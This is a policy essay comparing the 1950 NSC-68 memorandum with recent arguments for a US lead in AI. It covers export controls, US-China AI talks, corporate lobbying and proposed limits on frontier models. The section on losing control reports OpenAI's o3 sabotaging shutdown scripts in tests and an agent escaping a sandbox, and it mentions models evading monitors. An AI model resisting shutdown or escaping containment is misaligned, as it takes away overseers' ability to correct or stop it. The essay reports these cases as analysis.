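Abroad, the Commerce Department would help companies sell complete packages of American hardware, models and software to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance". This broke with Biden's last chip proposal, which would have limited access to compute around the world and had angered allies. But Chilukuri noticed a conflict between calling for dominance and asking allies to depend on American technology. Foreign governments already worried about relying on American cloud companies, and Washington had been using its economic power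 against them in trade disputes.

The Plan also has a safety programme. The administration acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and proposed research on understanding and controlling AI. Government experts would work with companies to test the most powerful models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but would have no power to stop a release.

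Another passage undercuts the idea of a race to build the best model. The administration judged that the bottleneck for AI was the "limited and slow adoption" of models, especially in large organisations, and no longer necessarily their supply. Jeffrey Ding made much the same point against Anthropic.

The Plan's moral argument is much less developed than NSC-68's. The administration wrote of free speech, "American values" and "authoritarian influence", and it wanted to test Chinese models for Communist Party censorship. But it did not base its case on defending democracy, and many of its remarks about values concerned disputes at home. For example, it wanted to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal guide to AI risk, and to buy models only from developers who kept them free of "top-down ideological bias". NSC-68 tied American power to a purpose that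 other free countries shared, but an allied government choosing between suppliers has little reason to value American dominance for its own sake.

### Selling chips to the rival

In the Plan, the administration called advanced compute essential for the economy and new military capabilities, and said the United States should deny it to foreign adversaries. It proposed chips that could report their location, new controls on the components of chipmaking machines, and tariffs to pressure allies that sold China what American companies could not. But a House committee found that the same government later approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months.

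The reasoning came from David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports his view that China should run its AI on American chips rather than have a reason to develop its own. He said that victory means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events had already proved wrong. If there is no decisive technology to reach first, the US has less reason to deny China chips.

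Sacks's case is reasonable if AI changes the balance of power slowly. Chinese developers who get used to Nvidia's chips have less reason to switch to Huawei's, and the sales help fund American companies' research. But Huawei makes so few chips that Chinese companies would probably buy American ones in addition to Huawei's. The Institute for Progress estimates that unrestricted sales of even an older Nvidia chip would remove most of the American advantage in new compute. A government that expected AGI within a few years would be very unlikely to accept that.

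### More testing, but the same race

In June 2026 the administration became more cautious. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes an executive order of 2 June and a national security memorandum of 6 June. Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and their developers can choose to submit them for government testing before release. The order also created a clearinghouse where government and industry can share information about software flaws and repair them.

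The memorandum directed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster but test it rigorously. It prohibited using AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans and let the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly acted against its policy.

Klare gives three reasons for the change. First, advanced models had sometimes evaded their developers' limits. Second, Anthropic had refused in February to let the Pentagon use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk". Third, after Claude Mythos arrived, officials at first tried to restrict access to it, but experts soon realised that other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar models or would have them before long.

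The dispute with Anthropic was about who controls military AI, and the memorandum strengthened the government's position. Only the other two reasons concern the danger of the technology itself, and the administration responded to that danger with a voluntary test for companies.

Some of Trump's supporters wanted a fuller strategy. In May, Mahmood (2026) argued in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that releases of new models had become "national security events". He wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, and invoked the boldness of the Cold War generation. Mahmood estimated that freely downloadable models catch up with the best ones in three months on average, which leaves defenders little time to prepare. He wanted stricter export controls, better security at AI companies,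 and tools to track and "potentially disable" dangerous foreign projects.

Mahmood's last and most serious proposal was that the United States should be able to sabotage others' superintelligence projects, as Katzke and Futerman had warned China might do to an American one. He also wanted adversaries to prove by technical means that they were not using AI to threaten Americans, but he did not say what the United States would let them verify in return.

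On 18 August the administration released a broader document of its own, the first National Security Science and Technology Strategy since 1995. *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (Willrich, 2026) lists its four aims: keeping a technological advantage on the battlefield, making critical systems more resilient, speeding up research, and protecting that research from China and other rivals. The first aim covers AI and autonomy as well as undersea and space technology. The administration added that resilience "cannot mean halting technological progress", so its new caution had not changed the basic policy.

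### Talking to Beijing about superintelligence

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, explains why both sides might want one. In it, Xiao Qian argued that governments may find it hard to tell an AI malfunction from a deliberate attack, and that this doubt could make a crisis worse. Xiao put most of the blame for mistrust on Washington's talk of "winning the AI race". That account is one-sided, but the case for a way to exchange warnings doesn't depend on who is to blame.

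Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side of the AI talks with China. That spring he had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. On 20 September he proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). He kept chip controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry described the AI talks as part of the trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

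Progress then came quickly:

- **25–26 September:** After a summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a further dialogue in November, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, channel. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.
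- **10 November:** Bessent said the two sides would discuss how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).
- **19 November:** Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
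- **20 November:** Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The last agreement extends the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to all military uses of AI, but it is vague about how a human must "take part", which could mean approving each target or only switching on a drone swarm and leaving it unsupervised. The dialogue did not commit either country to slow down, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance reports that Washington had tightened its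 limits on advanced chip exports just before the meeting.

The dialogue is closer to the crisis hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than to an arms control treaty. Still, it began without the commanding lead that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic thought the United States should have before it bargained. In 2024 Ylli Bajraktari did not know who would represent the United States in such talks, and by 2026 the Treasury secretary was doing so.

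### Who promoted the race

Companies had been using the race argument in Washington for years. According to Transformer, it took hold in 2017, when Beijing announced its AI goals for 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. Transformer's article shows that the same argument has since been used to support many different policies.

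| Company | How it used the argument | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War" | More military spending on AI |
| Palantir | Warning that either America or its adversaries will own AI | A larger military role for AI |
| OpenAI | More than 30 mentions of China in its advice on the Action Plan | Data centres, government adoption and looser copyright rules |
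| Meta | Advertisements by a group it funds | No patchwork of state AI laws |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Website warning that a California safety bill would help China | Defeat of the bill |
| Nvidia | Claim that America wins by sharing its technology | Weaker export controls |
| Anthropic | Warning that China could overtake the United States | Tighter export controls |

Some of them benefited from it. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million for candidates friendly to AI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners who called for a Manhattan Project, has advised Palantir's chief executive and is now an under secretary of state.

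The companies give other reasons. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), Aaron Levie of the software company Box praised the Plan for removing roadblocks and focusing on AI's benefits. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, welcomed faster permits, worker training and clearer rules. These are ordinary business reasons, and most of them would hold even if China had no AI industry. Several executives probably fear China too, even if they also profit from the argument.

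Nvidia and Anthropic both say their chip policies would win the race, but they cannot both be right. An official who accepts that the United States must win therefore still has to decide separately about chip sales, state laws and safety testing. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done in Washington. NSC-68's supporters also campaigned to persuade the public, but today's campaign comes largely from companies that want something from the government. Transformer's main funder also supported research groups that helped shape Biden's chip controls.

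Transformer also doubts that China is in the same race. China's main AI plan focuses on using AI throughout industry and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In its latest five-year plan, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and it has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute for one project. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project but weaker evidence that the United States can relax, because the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and American companies got ahead without a state project either.

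The race language may also weaken people in China who want safety rules. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, just as the White House published the Action Plan, a Chinese participant told Samm Sacks that the plan's opening sentence had made their work much harder.

### No equivalent of Korea

The Korean War persuaded a reluctant president and made Congress willing to pay. No event since 2024 has had that effect on AI policy.

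DeepSeek's R1, a strong Chinese model released on the day Trump took office, was the nearest thing to a foreign shock. David Sacks said it showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order. But Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out, so R1 was mostly another argument for what he already meant to do. It resembled the Soviet atomic test of 1949, which showed that a rival was catching up but did not force Washington to act at once.

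Mythos did more to change policy, but an American company built it and there had been no attack. The government responded with more testing and better defences, becoming somewhat more careful rather than hurrying as it had after war broke out in Korea.

The AI buildup also depended less on a war. In 1950 only Congress could pay for bombers and divisions, but American companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars of their own money on data centres, according to Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in Transformer. The Pentagon's AI budget request for 2024 was about $1.8 billion. A crisis might still lead the government to do what companies cannot or will not do, such as take over AGI research, ban chip sales completely or require safety tests.

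## What the arguments share and where they differ

The table sets NSC-68 beside the four recent cases for an American or democratic lead in AI.

| Case | Moral contrast | Source of threat | Critical date | Superiority sought | Place of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSC-68 (1950) | Free society and slave society | The Kremlin design, soon backed by atomic bombs | 1954 | Overall power and military strength | After the buildup; until then, a tactic |
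| Special Competitive Studies Project (2024) | Democracies and autocracies | China, with Russia, Iran and North Korea | 2025–2030 | Innovation in AI and five other technologies | With allies; almost none with rivals |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Free world and dictatorship | China with superintelligence; superintelligence that nobody controls | AGI by 2027, superintelligence by 2030 | An AI lead of about two years | An offer to China once victory is clear |
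| Anthropic (May 2026) | Democracy and automated repression | The Chinese Communist Party with powerful AI | 2028 | An AI lead of 12 to 24 months | Safety talks now, wider terms from a lead |
| US government (since 2025) | American values, mostly in passing | Chinese technology setting the world's standards | None | Dominance of the world market | Talks on incidents and oversight, alongside the race |

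The critical dates mark different kinds of events. In NSC-68, 1954 was the year when the Soviet Union would have enough bombs to do serious damage. Aschenbrenner's 2027 and Anthropic's 2028 are mainly forecasts of what American companies will build. Slowing American work on the bomb would not have delayed the Soviet arsenal, except by leaving Soviet spies less to steal. In AI, the rival's timetable depends much more on the leader's, because Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Rapid American progress therefore helps China advance, and an American slowdown would probably slow China somewhat too. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both want to cut that link through tighter security and a crackdown on distillation.

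Unlike the others, the government says little about freedom and has no critical date, which helps explain its chip sales to China. The moral contrast seems to matter less to policy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both link a more democratic world to democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do, but their companies have lobbied for quite different policies.

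### Why the resemblance settles nothing

NSC-68 was right about some things and wrong about others. Its warning about piecemeal aggression came true within twelve weeks, but its principle that a defeat anywhere is a defeat everywhere served the United States badly in Indochina. A later argument's resemblance to the whole paper does not show which parts it has inherited. The resemblance therefore doesn't justify critics of the AI race who dismiss the AI arguments because they think NSC-68 exaggerated, or supporters who trust those arguments because they think NSC-68 won the Cold War.

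Almost any warning about a rival has these shared features. In the 1930s Winston Churchill warned of a brutal regime, dwindling time to act and a democracy that was arming too slowly. He overstated the size of the German air force but was right about Hitler. The Gaither panel gave a similar warning in 1957, and its forecast of Soviet missiles was badly wrong. Nobody could have judged from these features alone which warning was more accurate. Part of the likeness in the Special Competitive Studies Project's case comes from borrowed chapter titles, which are no evidence about China either way.

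Because the arguments are similar, the weaknesses historians have found in NSC-68 suggest what to check in the AI argument. Historians compared NSC-68's numbers with what the Soviet Union actually had, and its account of the Kremlin with what Stalin did. Researchers can make the same comparisons for China, though much of the evidence is still secret or does not exist yet.

### What China has

NSC-68 warned that the Soviet Union, though poorer than the United States, had already mobilised. In AI, the United States is both richer and more fully mobilised than China. Its companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, and by most estimates it has about ten times China's compute. Transformer notes that Zhipu, one of the Chinese labs that openly pursue AGI, had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion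 into OpenAI.

That comparison somewhat overstates the American advantage, because Zhipu is a fairly small company and giants such as Alibaba can pay for AI out of their own revenue. Chinese banks are also helping to fund AI, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in investment. Even so, no public evidence suggests that China has made up for its lack of chips through mobilisation, as the Soviet Union did with its army.

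Spending may be a poor measure, though. NSC-68 claimed that Moscow got more "fighting value" for each dollar, and people now make a similar claim about Chinese labs. DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for under $6 million. That figure excludes research and failed experiments, so it greatly understates the full cost, but R1 was still good enough to alarm investors. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, put Nvidia's loss of market value on 27 January 2025 at about $589 billion, the largest one-day loss for any American company.

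The closest equivalent to comparing bomb counts is measuring the gap between the best American and Chinese models, which is only a matter of months. According to a commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Chinese models have persistently followed the American ones, with the gap narrowing or widening slightly at times. Their openness has also attracted customers abroad, including some American technology companies.

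How worrying this is depends on how China got so close. Dodge and Hochberg consider it almost certain that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of Western models, and Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs of harvesting Claude's answers on a large scale. If this kind of copying, known as distillation, explains most of the progress, Chinese labs can draw nearly level but will struggle to pass the models they copy. The Soviet record is a reason not to rely on that. The first Soviet atomic bomb was nearly a copy of an American design, and the Tu-4 bomber was a copy of the American B-29. Within about six years of first testing that bomb, Soviet engineers had hydrogen bombs and long-range bombers of their own design.

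Military AI is much harder to measure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what a model can do are often inaccurate. NATO's figure of 175 Soviet divisions misled people even though divisions are large and visible. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the best models. Officials who needed that advice in August 2026 presumably had no estimate as definite as a forecast of 200 bombs.

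The evidence of hostile use is firmer. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, for 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a spying campaign. The group targeted about thirty companies and government bodies and broke into roughly four. (By their own account, Dodge and Hochberg had Claude write most of their paper's description of the campaign.) The campaign shows that people working for the Chinese state will use AI against other countries, but it is weak evidence about Chinese AI because the spies chose an American model.

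### What China wants

China's published plans are better evidence of its aims than anything NSC-68 offered about the Kremlin. According to Transformer, the main plan, the AI+ Initiative, leaves out AGI, and its most urgent purposes are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology useful in many industries more than a machine that overtakes humanity.

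Chinese researchers also disagree about how to get to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to it, doubts that scaling up language models will be enough and thinks AGI will need a body that acts in the physical world. A government that shared his view would have less reason to put all its resources into data centres. China's shortage of advanced chips may have made that view more attractive.

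Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, draws the strongest conclusion from this evidence. He calls the story of a race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could bring about the race it describes. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he writes that the narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He identifies U.S. companies as the ones racing in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

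He is persuasive about the Chinese state, which has not pooled the country's chips and lets companies give away their best models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race have not appeared. There are some signs of change. Reuters reported that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, for security reasons. CNAS finds AGI "moving up the priority list" in Beijing, though it is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley and may never be.

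But "fiction" is too strong a word for the Chinese companies, which are competing for the frontier even if the government's plans leave that goal out. Several say they want AGI, and their models stay close behind the best American ones. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of public tenders that found at least eleven Chinese entities had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services.

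The evidence for the Chinese threat is mixed, as it was for the Soviet threat in NSC-68. China is a serious competitor with an authoritarian government and a record of hacking, which is enough reason for American labs to protect their models. Little public evidence supports the claim that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence, though published plans can mislead and nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what the secret ones contain. NSC-68 was written under the same uncertainty about Stalin's plans, and it relied on a theory of what such a regime must want.

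### A weapon that might not obey

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats the danger of losing control of the winning weapon as the main break with earlier arms races, which already carried the dangers of being overtaken and of stumbling into war. The United States could have an accident with an atomic bomb, but bombs have no aims of their own, so building more of them did not make it more likely that they would take over. In an AI race, the winner could be the first to be harmed if it lost control of its system.

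Some of the evidence comes from laboratory tests. According to Dodge and Hochberg, Palisade Research tested in May 2025 whether AI models would let someone shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it did. These situations were contrived, and a model that edits a script in a test is far from able to resist a government. But incidents have also occurred outside such experiments. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing models.

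Experts disagree about the risk from power-seeking AI. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that it would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar's review of the evidence that year concluded that nobody could be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large risk of catastrophe or that it posed none.

NSC-68 assumed that greater American strength made Americans safer. That reasoning no longer carries over if the risk of losing control of AI is even moderately large. A lead in AI makes a country safer only while it can control what it has built, and the effort to gain the lead may use up the time needed to learn how. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a double-digit percent chance of losing control rather than fall behind, and compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The danger also gives Washington and Beijing a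 common interest in avoiding an AI that neither can control.

### Companies, customers and short leads

Truman could have postponed the hydrogen bomb in January 1950 by saying no, but a president can't slow AI so simply, because several companies are building it with their own money and each fears the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among American AI developers that progress may soon need to slow and that no lab can risk slowing alone. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI if necessary.

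The AI labs worried largely about one another. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, he blamed a race between Anthropic and OpenAI and said neither was acting responsibly. This problem had no counterpart in NSC-68, because the Army and the Air Force competed for money but could not build rival atomic arsenals and sell access to them.

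The American and Chinese economies are also tied together in a way that the American and Soviet economies never were. Within weeks of R1's release, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon were offering it to customers. Chinese developers reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud in China after OpenAI had supposedly blocked access from the country. These ties give Washington a means of pressure it lacked in 1950, when it could not cut off the Soviet supply of uranium. They also make restrictions hard to enforce, because customers want ways round them and sellers would like to help.

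The leads at stake are short. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, though the American stockpile grew faster than the Soviet one for years afterwards. The Lowy Institute's commentary argues that if the United States built the first superintelligence, China would probably build one soon after, unless the American advantage was immediately decisive. CNAS recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, which assumes that the country in second place could still catch up.

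A lead of months could still matter if AI speeds up AI research enough for the leader to widen its lead. Otherwise the leader has to turn its better models into wealth and power, which CNAS warns may not be worth the effort and could sometimes fail altogether. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure a nuclear power might take to protect its deterrent. If he is right, a short lead would be worth much less than Aschenbrenner thought, and China would have less reason to attack to prevent such a lead.

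A last difference is how much the technology itself threatens the leading country's own people. Nitze worried in 1950 that a long arms race might turn the United States into a garrison state, but he meant the taxes, secrecy and discipline that would come with the bombs. The bombs themselves were useless for watching or policing Americans, whereas AI is very good at watching people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. The moral contrast between democracy and dictatorship therefore depends on what courts and legislatures do to limit those who control the technology, as well as on which country leads.

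### Agreement as a trap

In July 2026, Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy and the physicist Michael Hochberg argued against any arms control for AI. Their reasoning goes further than that of NSC-68, which said control would have to wait for a drastic change in Soviet policy. Dodge and Hochberg put the chance that a treaty would limit advanced AI work in autocracies at "essentially zero".

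They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because American courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that inspectors could not catch the cheating, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email "with no inspectable change in inventory". When China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, they saw it as an attempt to write the rules and slow the leader. Instead of a treaty, they would deny China chips, chipmaking tools and skilled people. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these chokepoints has a half-life of five to ten years.

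People with different politics also support the general point about counting. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania, finds traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI, though its contributors propose new kinds of agreement, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

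Dodge and Hochberg's explanation of Chinese motives is weaker. They say China favours limits because it is behind. The Soviet Union had the opposite interest while it was behind in the Cold War, and accepted a freeze on missiles only once it had roughly caught up. China would gain from a freeze only if it could cheat undetected, so their argument depends almost entirely on verification.

The record of arms treaties is less one-sided than they suggest. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention that banned it, but that treaty had no inspectors. The 1987 missile treaty did, and Moscow destroyed the missiles it banned, although Russia built a forbidden one many years later. An AI treaty could limit the size of training runs and track the chips used for them. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing hours cannot be inspected or capped, yet their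 own policy requires governments to know where the chips are. They admit that smugglers and cloud customers already get round the controls. If chips are too hard to track for a treaty to work, keeping them from a rival will not be much easier.

The two also cite the shutdown tests as a sign that AI is developing "a mind of its own", a loose phrase meant for laymen, yet they recommend going as fast as possible. Even if speed is the right response to China, it is an odd way to respond to a machine that resists being turned off.

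### Limits proposed by the leaders

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI and write that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. But the limits could rise only as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

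As a yardstick they suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of *N* words and gives the word that actually comes next a probability *p* each time. (Real models use pieces of words.) Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over the passage, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p* )

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower scores, so the limit would set a minimum score, and no lab could go below it until people could monitor models that scored that low well enough.

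Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He shared Anthropic's figures and agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but he found three faults in the measure. The largest is that perplexity describes only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. It misses reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code.

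His figures appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could worsen its score without weakening its model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the comic example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI with the wrong aims. He would keep the measure but add measures of the finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitors, and how much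 it speeds up AI research.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much a limit on perplexity would achieve by itself. Freely downloadable models with equal pretraining scores still improved about half as fast as the best downloadable models did, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that held for the leading labs, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress, which would be a substantial slowdown for so crude a rule. Larsen and colleagues also judge the proposal good, but weaker than other ways of slowing AI.

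Anthropic's May paper called a lead a prerequisite for good terms with authoritarian states. In September its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly, though he still warned against leaving AI to authoritarian powers. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026) lists them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the whole frontier. The proposal for embedded evaluators resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's argument that nobody could police atomic plants from outside.

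Anthropic also acted alone. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

These proposals reverse the order NSC-68 recommended, since the leaders are offering limits before they have the margin they once said they needed. If the American lead is six months and every leading American lab paused for six weeks while Chinese labs kept working, the pause would use up a quarter of that lead. A limit on the most capable models would also bind American labs first, and Chinese labs could keep advancing until they reached it. A fixed limit that lasted longer than the lead could therefore erase it, unless Chinese labs relied so heavily on copying that they slowed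 down too.

Constantin notes that OpenAI's post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that exceeded it. Those gaps matter less among American companies, which Congress could regulate, than between the United States and China. Measuring perplexity requires access to the raw model before reinforcement learning, and a lab could show inspectors the wrong model. Checking a few dozen large data centres would still demand much less than the UN plan of the 1940s, which required free access to all Soviet territory. But each government would be letting its rival's inspectors near what it most feared they would steal, so the tests would probably have to run on the owner's machines, with both sides watching.
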